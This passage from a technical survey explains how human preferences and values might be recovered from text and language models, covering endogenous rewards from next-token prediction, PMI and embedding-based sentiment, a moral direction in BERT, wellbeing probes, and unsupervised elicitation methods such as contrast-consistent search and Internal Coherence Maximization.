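Yet people constantly judge each other's motives, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and which ways of pursuing them are sensible. A machine can't get these assumptions from observing behaviour, so it would need another source.

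### Motives that people write down

People's reasoning can be evidence of what they want. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, and she decides to call his bet. She may want money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, and have judged from his confident manner that he will probably win, which she hopes will flatter him. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, but her call fits both. Somebody who could read her reasoning line by line could tell which goal she had, provided the labels in it meant what they seemed to mean.

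A diary might do almost as well, and people write a great deal about their own and each other's motives. Armstrong later suggested that such writing offers a way around the theorem. Russell had questioned whether the theorem mattered in practice. He pointed to a game that the chess champion Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake. Armstrong agreed, but replied that he had sometimes tried to lose to his young daughter without making it obvious, and had failed. Context distinguishes the two cases, because the moves alone don't show what a large cash prize or a child's enjoyment means to a player. A language model might have learned this from books and conversations.

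Armstrong gave GPT-3 a prompt in which Kasparov moved his queen to one square when another would have been better, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3's answer was that he definitely did when the opponent was Deep Blue and the prize was $700,000. When he was playing his young daughter and trying to encourage her, the answer was that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game.

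A commenter who repeated Armstrong's test got the same results from a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. The original version, a base model trained only on text, gave a huge range of answers that were creative but unhelpful for this purpose. The test therefore can't show that the judgment came from text alone. It also doesn't show that text was insufficient, because a base model continues a prompt in any of the ways a document might, and it may have knowledge that a better prompt would bring out.

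Even a perfect score would not refute the theorem, as Armstrong acknowledged. Writing about motives is itself behaviour, and a sufficiently perverse population could always write the opposite of the truth. The method therefore has to assume that writers mostly mean what they say about motives. Given that one short assumption, text could supply thousands of others, such as that parents sometimes let their children win. Armstrong added a caveat about grounding, since the method connects descriptions of behaviour only to descriptions of goals.

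Another commenter doubted that text contains enough good explanations of the form "she did this, so she must want that", because goals are harder to put into words than actions. The commenter suggested instead using the model to estimate how likely the behaviour would be under each possible goal. Suppose that a player who wants to win makes the weak queen move one time in 20, and a player who wants to lose makes it one time in four. If the probability that Kasparov wants to beat Deep Blue is 99 per cent before the move, it is still about 95 per cent afterwards. If the probability that he wants to beat his daughter starts at 25 per cent, the same move lowers it to about 6 per cent. The results depend mostly on the starting probabilities, which is where the normative assumptions enter.

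### A reward function inside next-token prediction

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, went further and argued that training any language model to predict text is already a form of inverse reinforcement learning. They call the result the endogenous reward. Here the situation *s* is the text so far, the action *a* is the next token, and the new situation *s*′ is the text plus that token. The derivation has five steps.

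1. Assume that writers are noisily optimal. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the value to the writer of adding token *a*, counting the reward for that token and for everything likely to follow. This is called a soft Q-function, where "soft" refers to the noise. The writer picks *a* with probability

   π(*a*|*s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/α) / Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *b*)/α),

   where the sum runs over every possible token *b*. The scale parameter α sets the amount of noise. When it is small, the writer nearly always picks the best token.

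2. A language model computes its probabilities with the same formula. It gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and the formula turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the logits to make the corpus as probable as possible. Someone looking for the *Q* that best explained the corpus would maximise exactly the same quantity, so the trained logits are a solution for *Q*.

3. Let *V*(*s*) = α log Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *b*)/α), the value of having written *s* with the next token still to choose. The value of a token is its immediate reward plus the value of the text it leads to, or *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(*s*′). Rearranging this, a step known as the inverse Bellman operator, gives

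   *r*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*′).

4. Taking logarithms in step 1 gives *Q*(*s*, *a*) = α log π(*a*|*s*) + *V*(*s*). The reward for one token is therefore

   *r*(*s*, *a*) = α log π(*a*|*s*) + *V*(*s*) − *V*(*s*′).

5. Add up the rewards for a whole response. Each token's −*V*(*s*′) cancels the next token's +*V*(*s*), like the sections of a telescope sliding into each other. With the value after the last token set to zero, the total for a response *y* to a prompt *x* is

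   *r*(*x*, *y*) = α log π(*y*|*x*) + *V*(*x*).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. That comparison depends only on the log probability the model gives each response.

Suppose someone asks how to thank a neighbour for watering the plants. A model gives "Take her some flowers" a probability of 0.02 and "Offer to pay her" a probability of 0.005. With α = 1, the standard formula for predicting a preference from two rewards reduces to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005), which predicts that people will prefer the flowers 80 per cent of the time. The prediction would be 94 per cent with α = 2 and 67 per cent with α = 0.5. We can't tell from the corpus which α is right, because strong preferences expressed with a lot of noise produce the same text as weak preferences expressed with little. At best, the method recovers which answer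 people prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it.

Li and colleagues accept that nobody could recover the true reward function even from perfect knowledge of how writers behave. They prove a weaker result, that for a pair of responses *H* tokens long, the predicted preference differs from the true one by at most α*H*ε/2, where ε is the model's largest error in the log-probability of any token in any context. This guarantee weakens quickly as responses get longer. For responses of 100 tokens, with α = 1 and no error above about 1 per cent, the bound is 0.5, so a predicted preference of 80 per cent is compatible with a true preference of 30 per cent.

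Parts of the argument were already known. *From r to Q* (2024) had treated each token as a decision in this way. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues showed in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that one form of inverse reinforcement learning amounts to next-token prediction plus a weighted extra term. This term ties the probability of each token to a separate estimate of how valuable the text is before and after that token. Li and colleagues use a version without this term, so their inverse reinforcement learning is the same as next-token prediction.

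The proof that logits are a solution for *Q* is therefore weak evidence of what writers want. According to *Direct Value Optimization* (2025), any language model can be seen as an optimal soft Q-function under some reward. A model trained on telephone directories would also have an endogenous reward, which would be high for plausible telephone numbers. In terms of the theorem about planners, Li and colleagues fixed the planner in advance as noisily rational, so the resulting reward is a noisy version of the rational row in Ruth's table and is high for whatever people tend to write.

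### When people write what they do not want

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists two assumptions behind the endogenous reward. The first is that adding a token to a text has a single predictable result, which is plainly true. The second is that the training data consist of nearly optimal expert demonstrations, but much of the web is hard to describe that way.

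Suppose a model gives "delayed" a probability of 0.02 and "on time" a probability of 0.005 after the words "My flight was". The calculation that favoured the flowers now yields an 80 per cent preference for "delayed", although passengers do not want delays. This reflects reporting bias, since few people write about punctual flights. The writer may even be choosing her words optimally, since "delayed" is true and she wants sympathy or a refund. The reward concerns what she wants to write, so we need a further inference to learn what she wants to happen.

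The gap is narrower when the text is advice, because people who recommend something usually think it is good. But advice can be common for other reasons, such as being quick to type. Forum users often reply to a technical question with "Did you ever solve this?", which doesn't help the person who asked. A writer who habitually makes a mistake, such as putting "could of" for "could have", would also appear to prefer it, just as the late driver appears to prefer being late.

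A wording's probability also depends on how many other ways there are to say the same thing. Suppose ten wordings of one piece of advice each have probability 0.01, while a rival piece of advice has only one wording, with probability 0.02. People give the first advice five times as often, but the endogenous reward ranks every wording of it below the rival.

A corpus also has many authors. Suppose that half of a town's writers recommend cycling nine times out of ten and driving otherwise, while the other half do the reverse. A model trained on all of them would give each recommendation the same probability. The corresponding reward function would match someone with no preference between cycling and driving, although every writer in the town has one.

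These problems can get worse when a developer trains a model to maximise the reward. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* that a model rewarded with the log-probability of each token does best, at any given step, by choosing the most probable token. In creative writing, this pushes the model towards stock phrases. They tested the effect on a chat model that they had first trained on good examples of writing, using other language models as judges. Further training with its own log-probabilities as the reward still raised eight of nine scores. Eight of nine scores also rose for another model that already specialised in writing, but its score for literature and the arts fell from 70.6 to 69.6.

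To fix this, they added a bonus for tokens that training on good writing had made more probable, and made the bonus smaller for tokens that were already near certain. The second model's literature score then rose to 74.2. This suggests that the contrast between good and ordinary writing contains information about quality that raw probability doesn't capture, although someone still had to choose the good writing.

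### How well the endogenous reward matches human rankings

Li and colleagues tested their endogenous reward on RM-Bench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses in chat, mathematics, coding and safety. It was right 70.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 70.1 per cent for the best of the four trained reward models they listed and 64.6 per cent for a method that asks a language model whether a response is good.

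The endogenous reward tied with the trained reward model overall, but it did much better on chat (84.7 per cent against 69.5) and somewhat worse on the other three subjects. On the pairs the benchmark classes as hard, it was right 49.4 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, while the method of simply asking was right 57.8 per cent of the time.

The score came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, so what it had learned about good responses did not come from raw text alone. The proof also doesn't strictly cover this model, because it applies to logits that maximize the probability of a body of text, and training on preferences moves the logits away from that maximum.

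The researchers also changed the score by giving the first token full weight and each later token 7 per cent less than the one before, down to a floor of 3 per cent at the fiftieth token. With unequal weights the *V* terms no longer cancel, so the tested score is not the log-probability from the derivation. The benchmark shows that something in a chat model's logits predicts which responses people prefer, especially in chat, but not how much of this was there before the model was trained on preference data.

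In another experiment, which bears on the problem of many authors, they used instructions to give the same chat model four different roles, and tested each on preferences from academia, business, literature and entertainment. Each role did best on its own field. The academic version was right about 77 per cent of academic pairs, compared with 32 per cent for the literary version. On literary pairs, the literary version scored 63 per cent and the academic version 57. A prompt can therefore steer the endogenous reward towards the taste of a particular community, which helps if the user knows whose taste is relevant.

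Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give a reason to distrust scores based on the probability of exact wording. They compared two kinds of reward model trained on the same preference labels. An explicit reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the whole response. An implicit one uses the response's probability, normally divided by its probability under the model before this training.

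In a small experiment using two base models and two chat models, the researchers trained explicit and implicit models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement. Both kinds were right every time on the original responses. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit models were right only about 2 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing. Making one wording more probable takes probability away from other wordings, including those that mean the same thing.

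The gap was smaller in more realistic tests on six chat models. After training on general conversations, explicit models picked the preferred response in 75.2 per cent of new pairs and implicit models in 64.6 per cent. When the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, the figures were 66.5 and 60.2 per cent. But the implicit models did better on mathematics and code, scoring 72.0 per cent against 62.1 for the explicit models.

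Razin and colleagues also ruled out other explanations, including that implicit models struggle because they must learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. In a test about routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, an implicit model recognised valid routes with 99.3 per cent accuracy but could not produce any. Removing the division by the earlier probability did not close the gap, which matters here because the endogenous reward has no such division.

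These results don't directly apply to the endogenous reward, which uses no preference labels, whereas the implicit models learned from them. A base model's training data also expresses most ideas in many wordings. But both methods score exact strings of tokens, so either can give a good response a lower score because its wording is unusual.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence about base models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the probabilities the models assigned to 82 nouns, some related to relationships and others to individual achievement and freedom. Gemma ranked the relationship words higher than Llama did, and Llama ranked the achievement words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked about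 the worst thing instead. Both differences appeared in the base and chat versions of the models.

When Christian and colleagues treated the difference between the two chat models as a reward function, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lowest, apart from a formatting mark. They had to weight each difference by the word's probability, because raw log-probabilities gave extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would produce. Someone who read each model's probabilities as a record of what people value would get different answers from Google's model and Meta's.

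## Value judgments found in word statistics and model internals

The words that appear near a term are often a better guide to what people value than the probability of an exact wording. People tend to write "excellent" near things they praise and "poor" near things they criticise, and a computer can count how often they do so without asking anyone.

### Counting praise and blame

Turney (2002), in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, used such counts to judge phrases from online reviews. They came from the search engine AltaVista, which covered about 350 million English web pages and could find words that occurred within ten words of each other. Writing *N* for a number of pages, the score of a phrase is

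log₂ [ *N*(phrase near "excellent") × *N*("poor") / ( *N*(phrase near "poor") × *N*("excellent") ) ].

If a word occurs near "excellent" on 400 pages and near "poor" on 50, and the two anchor words are equally common, the anchors' counts cancel and the word scores log₂(400/50) = log₂ 8 = 3. A score of zero means that the word is equally associated with both anchors, and each extra point doubles the ratio. AltaVista actually found "excellent" on about 11.1 million pages and "poor" on 9.6 million. That difference would lower the score to 2.79, because any word is slightly more likely to appear near the more common anchor by chance.

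Turney and Littman (2003), in *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, used seven anchors on each side, including "good", "nice" and "fortunate" for praise and "bad", "nasty" and "unfortunate" for blame. Their score for a word *w* is

Σ PMI(*w*, praise anchor) − Σ PMI(*w*, blame anchor),

where PMI(*a*, *b*) = log₂ [ *p*(*a* near *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ]. PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is zero when two words occur together exactly as often as chance would predict. With one anchor on each side, *p*(*w*) cancels and Turney's earlier formula is left.

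They tested the score on 3,596 words that a dictionary for social scientists marks as positive or negative. Always answering "negative" would be right 55 per cent of the time. The score was right 61 per cent of the time with counts from 10 million words of text, 76 per cent with about two billion words, and 83 per cent with about 100 billion. On the half of the words with the strongest scores, it reached 95 per cent with the largest corpus. Text therefore contains evidence of whether a word is positive or negative, but a small sample contains little of it.

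The method also needs a person to choose its anchor words, though fourteen well-chosen words were enough to define what the program should detect. When Turney and Littman replaced them with equally common words that had the same labels in the dictionary, such as "commission" and "classic" for praise and "pick" and "capital" for blame, accuracy fell sharply. Many of the new words are good or bad only in some contexts.

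Turney classified 410 reviews as favourable or unfavourable by averaging the scores of each review's phrases. This method was 74 per cent accurate, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing "favourable". Accuracy was 84 per cent for cars but only 66 per cent for films. One five-star review of *The Matrix* praised a character for seeming "even more evil". The phrase "more evil" occurs about 80 times as often near "poor" as near "excellent", after adjusting for how common those two words are, so it lowered the review's score. The phrase's negative score correctly reflected that evil is bad, but the reviewer had enjoyed watching an evil character.

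### Pleasantness in word vectors

Two words can appear in similar contexts without ever appearing together, and simply counting how often they appear together misses this similarity. A word embedding captures it by giving each word a list of numbers, often 300 of them, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Each list is a vector in a space with one dimension per number. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

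In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as sweet–sour and rugged–delicate. Much of the variation in the answers reflected whether a word was good or bad. Psychologists now call this dimension valence, or pleasantness, and have collected ratings of it for thousands of words.

Plisiecki (2026), in *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, looked for value judgments in GloVe, a word embedding trained only on web text (42 billion tokens). Using ratings of 13,915 English words, he fitted the direction in the embedding space that best predicted pleasantness. Words' positions along this direction correlated with their pleasantness ratings at 0.73, so it accounts for slightly more than half of the variation in those ratings. Correlations were lower for how much control a word suggests (0.67) and how exciting it is (0.58).

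Other studies suggest that words' pleasantness is fairly stable across languages and periods. Toney and Caliskan (2021), in *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*, found that words for things other than social groups kept similar associations in seven languages and over 200 years of English. They scored each word by its similarity to a list of pleasant words minus its similarity to a list of unpleasant ones, without fitting anything to human ratings. For seven sets of English word vectors, these scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.82 to 0.88. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) reports that English, Polish and French word vectors largely share a direction for pleasantness, with the clearest agreement between English and Polish. Large language models can also rate words when asked. Wu, Conde and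 colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, note that these ratings match people's well for pleasantness but much less well for sensory features.

Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, had people rate 100,000 words from 24 corpora in ten languages for pleasantness and found that both common and rare words lean positive. The midpoint of the scale is therefore not a neutral baseline, and a corpus with more pleasant words than unpleasant ones doesn't show that its writers were content. Comparing words' scores with each other is safer than interpreting each score on its own.

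### Associations that people share but may not endorse

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) compared word vectors with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as quickly as they can. People are much faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed. The paper treated closeness between vectors as the counterpart of sorting speed.

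For each word *w*, they computed

*s*(*w*) = average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words.

They then took the average of *s* for flowers, subtracted the average for insects, and divided by the standard deviation of *s* over both groups. The result is an effect size, which here cannot exceed 2. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), lists the 25 flowers, 25 insects, 25 pleasant words (such as "caress" and "sunrise") and 25 unpleasant words (such as "filth" and "prison") used in the test. All of them came from the original psychological study.

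| Comparison | Effect size in GloVe | Effect size in people |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers more pleasant than insects | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Musical instruments more pleasant than weapons | 1.53 | 1.66 |
| European American names more pleasant than African American names | 1.41 | 1.17 |

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly. The human figures reflect how much reaction times vary, while the GloVe figures reflect how much words vary, and an embedding has no individual subjects. Still, GloVe, which was trained only on text, shows the same direction of association as the human data in all three cases, including the one involving insects.

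The results for names show a problem with reading such associations as preferences. In a field experiment, researchers sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the name, and applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to be offered an interview. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that those names were also closer to pleasant words in GloVe, with an effect size of 1.50. The embedding therefore matches the employers' behaviour, which is a kind of revealed preference, but many of those employers would presumably reject that preference if someone pointed it out to them.

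Some associations do not reflect a hidden attitude to the thing itself. The verb "cause", for example, usually appears near words for bad things, since people write about causing damage and delays more than about causing joy. Linguists call this semantic prosody. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by Hauser and Schwarz, who collected words that people rate as neutral but that usually occur near good or bad things. On quick association tasks, people responded to these words as if they were good or bad. A score based on neighboring words would also treat them as good or bad, which may or may not be a mistake. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) offers a method for tracing an embedding's biases back to their sources in the corpus, which could help to tell prejudice from an accident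 of usage.

### A moral direction in BERT

A single vector for "kill" cannot distinguish killing people from killing time. Later models avoid this by computing a vector for a whole sentence. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for moral judgments in BERT, a model trained to predict hidden words in books and Wikipedia. Their sentence vectors came from SBERT, a version of BERT trained further to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. SBERT was trained only on text, but the further training means it is not strictly a base model.

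They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and computed a vector for each. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary next most, and so on. The first component accounted for about 26 per cent of the variation, with things people should do at its positive end and things they shouldn't at its negative end. The moral score of any new phrase is its position along this component.

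To check the scores, the researchers put 117 yes-or-no questions to 29 students and, separately, 234 people online. The correlation with BERT's scores was 0.78 for the students' answers and 0.79 for the online answers. In the table, 1 means everyone said yes and −1 means everyone said no, and BERT's scores are scaled so that "killing people" gets −1.

| Action | BERT | Students | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
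| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

BERT's score separates crimes from courtesies well, but eating meat and stealing both score −0.6. Its answer about the gun matches one group but not the other, so no single score could have matched both.

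In a harder test, the direction also picked the more acceptable sentence in 84 per cent of 966 pairs, without training on any of them. The sentences in each pair differ in a few words, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. But the direction depended on the choice of verbs. When Schramowski and colleagues started from random sets of verbs, the first component accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variation, and its correlation with people's answers ranged from none to moderate. The original verbs, like Turney and Littman's anchors, determined which distinction the method found.

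The researchers then used the score to censor GPT-2, a text-only base model. At each step they added each likely next word to the text so far, scored the result with BERT's moral direction, and discarded words that took the score below zero, always keeping at least five candidates. The chance that GPT-2 produced something toxic at least once in ten attempts fell from 29 to 7 per cent for harmless prompts and from 71 to 31 per cent for toxic ones. BERT's direction is therefore good enough to guide another model's writing. The experiment changed nothing inside either model, so it doesn't show whether BERT or GPT-2 relies on a moral direction of its own.

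The more recent *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such directions transfer well between kinds of writing. The study used a small multilingual sentence-embedding model and found the direction more simply, by subtracting the average vector of unpleasant sentences from the average vector of pleasant ones. A direction taken from literary texts, including nineteenth-century Danish hymns, predicted people's ratings of Facebook posts with a rank correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.68 for a direction taken from Facebook posts themselves.

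The title refers to the neutral sentences, which lie to one side of the line between the other two groups, so the whole set forms a curve. If pleasantness were a straight line, they would lie halfway between those groups. Lyngbaek and colleagues conclude that neutrality has content of its own. A bus timetable and a review that balances praise against complaint could both score near zero, but only the review contains information about what its writer likes.

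### Wellbeing in one component

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) used principal component analysis to study how pleasant a situation is for the person in it. The scenarios came from part of the ETHICS dataset, a collection of moral judgments by English-speaking crowdworkers. Workers wrote short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant a typical American would find them. Other workers then ranked the scenarios too, and pairs that caused much disagreement were removed. In one pair, someone buys a toothbrush with soft bristles or one that hurts their gums. In another, someone eats a sour apple or a sour Tide Pod (a laundry detergent capsule).

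The procedure had three steps.

1. Compute a vector for each scenario in the training set, and rescale the numbers so that each has the same average and spread.
2. Find the principal components, without using the workers' rankings.
3. Fit a simple classifier that compares two scenarios by their positions on the chosen components. With one component, the rankings serve only to settle which end is the pleasant one and where to put the cut-off.

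The first component alone of the vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, a model based on GPT-3, picked the more pleasant scenario 73.9 per cent of the time. BERT-large had scored 74.6 per cent after training on all the roughly 14,000 labelled pairs. So a single direction found without the labels did almost as well as a network trained on them, although that network was older and weaker.

This was the best of many results. Averaged over prompts and model sizes, the first component scored between 52.5 and 63.2 per cent across the four model families, against 50 per cent for guessing. Using 300 components raised the best score to 81.8 per cent. By the same calculation as for the film reviews, an accuracy of 73.9 per cent means the vectors supply at least 0.17 bits of the one bit needed to decide a pair, and 81.8 per cent means at least 0.32 bits.

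Larger models never did worse than smaller ones in the same family when the classifier used 300 components. With only one component, larger models could do worse, as happened with Microsoft's DeBERTa. In an earlier write-up, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023), DeBERTa's accuracy with ten components rose and then fell as the models grew. A larger model might hold more information about wellbeing but spread it over more directions, or its first components might capture something else.

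Freire and colleagues point out that the dataset is itself a form of supervision. Its creators chose pairs that are alike in most respects except pleasantness, so pleasantness is likely to be one of the main ways the scenarios vary. In a random sample of web pages, the first component would more likely separate news from recipes. The result shows that the vectors contain information about wellbeing, which is easy to find for someone who already has a collection of texts about wellbeing.

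### What a probe shows

All of these directions are probes, simple readouts of the numbers inside a model. An accurate probe shows that the numbers contain information about the judgment in question, but some of its accuracy may come from the probe's own training. A classifier with 300 components has 300 adjustable weights, and from thousands of labelled pairs it could learn to combine components that individually track other things, such as injuries, meals or money, into a measure of pleasantness. A classifier with one component has almost no room to do this, so its accuracy of 73.9 per cent is better evidence about the model than the higher figure.

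One check is to train the same probe on shuffled labels, to see how much it can learn when the labels are meaningless. Another is to give the probe only the words of each text. If it does equally well, the model has contributed little. The toothbrush pair would fail the second check, because a list of pleasant and unpleasant words could get it right from "soft" and "hurt". The apple and the Tide Pod are both described as "tasty", "sweet" and "sour", so getting that pair right takes some knowledge of what happens to people who eat detergent.

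Researchers can also read information from a model that the model doesn't use. A sentence vector might preserve the tone of a text because it preserves most things about the text, even if the model's later steps don't use the tone. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the value that represents it and see whether the model behaves differently. Radford and colleagues changed the value of the sentiment unit in their Amazon-review model, and this affected what the model wrote. Plisiecki, Lyngbaek and colleagues, and Freire and colleagues read directions without altering them, so their results don't show whether the models use the information.

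An edit can change a model's output as intended and still leave it unclear what the edited direction represents. For example, if changing a direction makes a model's travel writing more cheerful, the direction controls tone. To show that it represents what people want, the edit would have to change which of two hotels the model expects a traveller to choose, preferably with both descriptions unchanged.

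In ordinary cases too, a direction that tracks whether things are described as good can fail to track which things people prefer. A visit to the dentist is less pleasant than an afternoon in the park, and a probe that matched the ETHICS rankings perfectly would rank it lower, but someone with toothache would rather see the dentist. People also want things they describe in flat or unhappy language, such as a refund, a divorce or an answer from the hospital.

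Plisiecki also measured desire directly, as one of 27 emotions that people had marked in 58,009 Reddit comments. He represented each comment by a weighted average of its word vectors and looked for the direction that best predicted each emotion. The correlation was 0.45 for gratitude and 0.44 for admiration, but only 0.14 for desire, so the direction for desire explained about 2 per cent of the variation. The result for desire may understate what the comments contain, because the averaging ignores word order and gives less weight to very common words like "want", which people usually use to say what they want.

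## Drawing preference judgments from models without human labels

A base model can contain information about what people prefer and still judge badly when prompted. Llama 3.1 70B, a text-only base model, did no better than chance when prompted to pick the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies. After it was trained on labels it had generated itself, its choices matched those of human judges 68 per cent of the time. The training used no human labels, so the improvement came mostly from information already in the model.

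One difficulty is that a base model may continue the prompt with a third reply or another question instead of an answer. Developers usually avoid this by supplying examples that people have labelled. The methods in this section use no human labels and instead require the model's answers to be consistent with each other.

### Answers that fit together

This line of work began with *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). The paper studied truth rather than preference, because a model trained to imitate people will repeat common mistakes even if its activations distinguish true statements from false ones. Its method, contrast-consistent search, has three steps.

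1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the two words themselves make little difference.
3. Train a probe that gives each version a probability *p* of being true, choosing the probe that minimises

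   [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Neither term uses the correct answers.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe trained without labels was right 71.2 per cent of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on correct answers gave 83.7. For GPT-J, a text-only base model, the probe trained without labels scored 61.7 per cent and direct questions 56.0. Some of the other models had already been trained on labelled tasks. Two of the datasets were about whether a reviewer was pleased, the closest the study came to preferences. The method also doesn't determine which of the probe's two sides means "yes", so Burns and colleagues used whichever gave the higher accuracy, though one answer from a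 person would usually be enough to decide.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that properties other than truth can also satisfy these two conditions. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe could set *p*(yes) = 1 and *p*(no) = 0 for every question with the property, and the reverse for every question without it. Both terms would then be zero. Which property a probe finds in practice depends on what stands out most in the activations.

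To show this, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and gave the prompts to Chinchilla, a text-only base model with 70 billion parameters. Probes that had identified favourable reviews well fell to 50 per cent accuracy, the same as guessing, and many of them sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again assigned at random, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. This is a problem for anyone looking for preferences, because Alice's opinion is also a preference, so a method that finds a preference in a text may find the wrong person's.

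### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) added the stronger requirement that the model be able to predict each label from all the others. Its algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that meets this requirement. If the labels all follow one concept, such as helpfulness, each should be easy to predict from the rest.

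They turned every task into claims that are true or false. For preferences, a claim has the form "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". Let *D* be the set of labelled claims, with *x*ᵢ for a claim and *y*ᵢ for its label. The mutual predictability of the set is

P(*D*) = Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other claims and their labels).

To get each probability, the researchers put the other claims and labels into the prompt and read off how likely the base model thinks *y*ᵢ is. They also count contradictions, I(*D*), such as calling A better than B and B better than A. The combined score is

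U(*D*) = α P(*D*) − I(*D*),

where α sets the balance between the two parts and usually starts at 50.

Three claims are enough to see how this works.

1. Thanking a helper is kinder than ignoring her.
2. Ignoring a helper is kinder than thanking her.
3. Returning a lost wallet is kinder than keeping it.

The first two claims make the same comparison in opposite directions, so exactly one should be true. The probabilities below are invented for a model that has an ordinary idea of kindness and tends somewhat to repeat a label it has just seen. A contradictory pair counts twice because the sum covers both orders.

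| Labels for claims 1, 2, 3 | Probability of each label given the other two | P(*D*) | I(*D*) | U(*D*) with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True, True | 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 | −0.72 | 2 | −38.1 |
| True, False, True | 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 | −1.36 | 0 | −68.1 |
| False, True, False | 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 | −1.94 | 0 | −96.9 |
| True, False, False | 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 | −3.04 | 0 | −151.8 |
| False, True, True | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | −4.14 | 0 | −206.8 |

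Labelling every claim true gets the best score, because the two-point penalty is small compared with the differences in predictability. Wen and colleagues ran into the same problem, so they added a repair step. Whenever two labels contradict each other, the algorithm tries the consistent ways of labelling that pair and keeps the one with the highest score. Here, with claim 3 labelled true, it would choose the labelling that scores −68.1 over the one that scores −206.8, which is the sensible answer.

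The labels "False, True, False" are just as consistent, and someone who read "kinder" as "less kind" would give them. They score lower only because the model has learned from text how people use "kinder". Behaviour alone could not distinguish the tenant's wish for a warm flat from the opposite wish, but in ICM a word in the claim resolves that kind of ambiguity.

A thousand claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, too many to check, so ICM uses a search modelled on simulated annealing.

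1. Pick a few claims, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Choose another claim, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. Repair any contradictions.
4. Keep the change if the score goes up. If the score drops by Δ, keep the change anyway with probability *e*^(−Δ/*T*).
5. Lower the temperature *T* a little and return to step 2.

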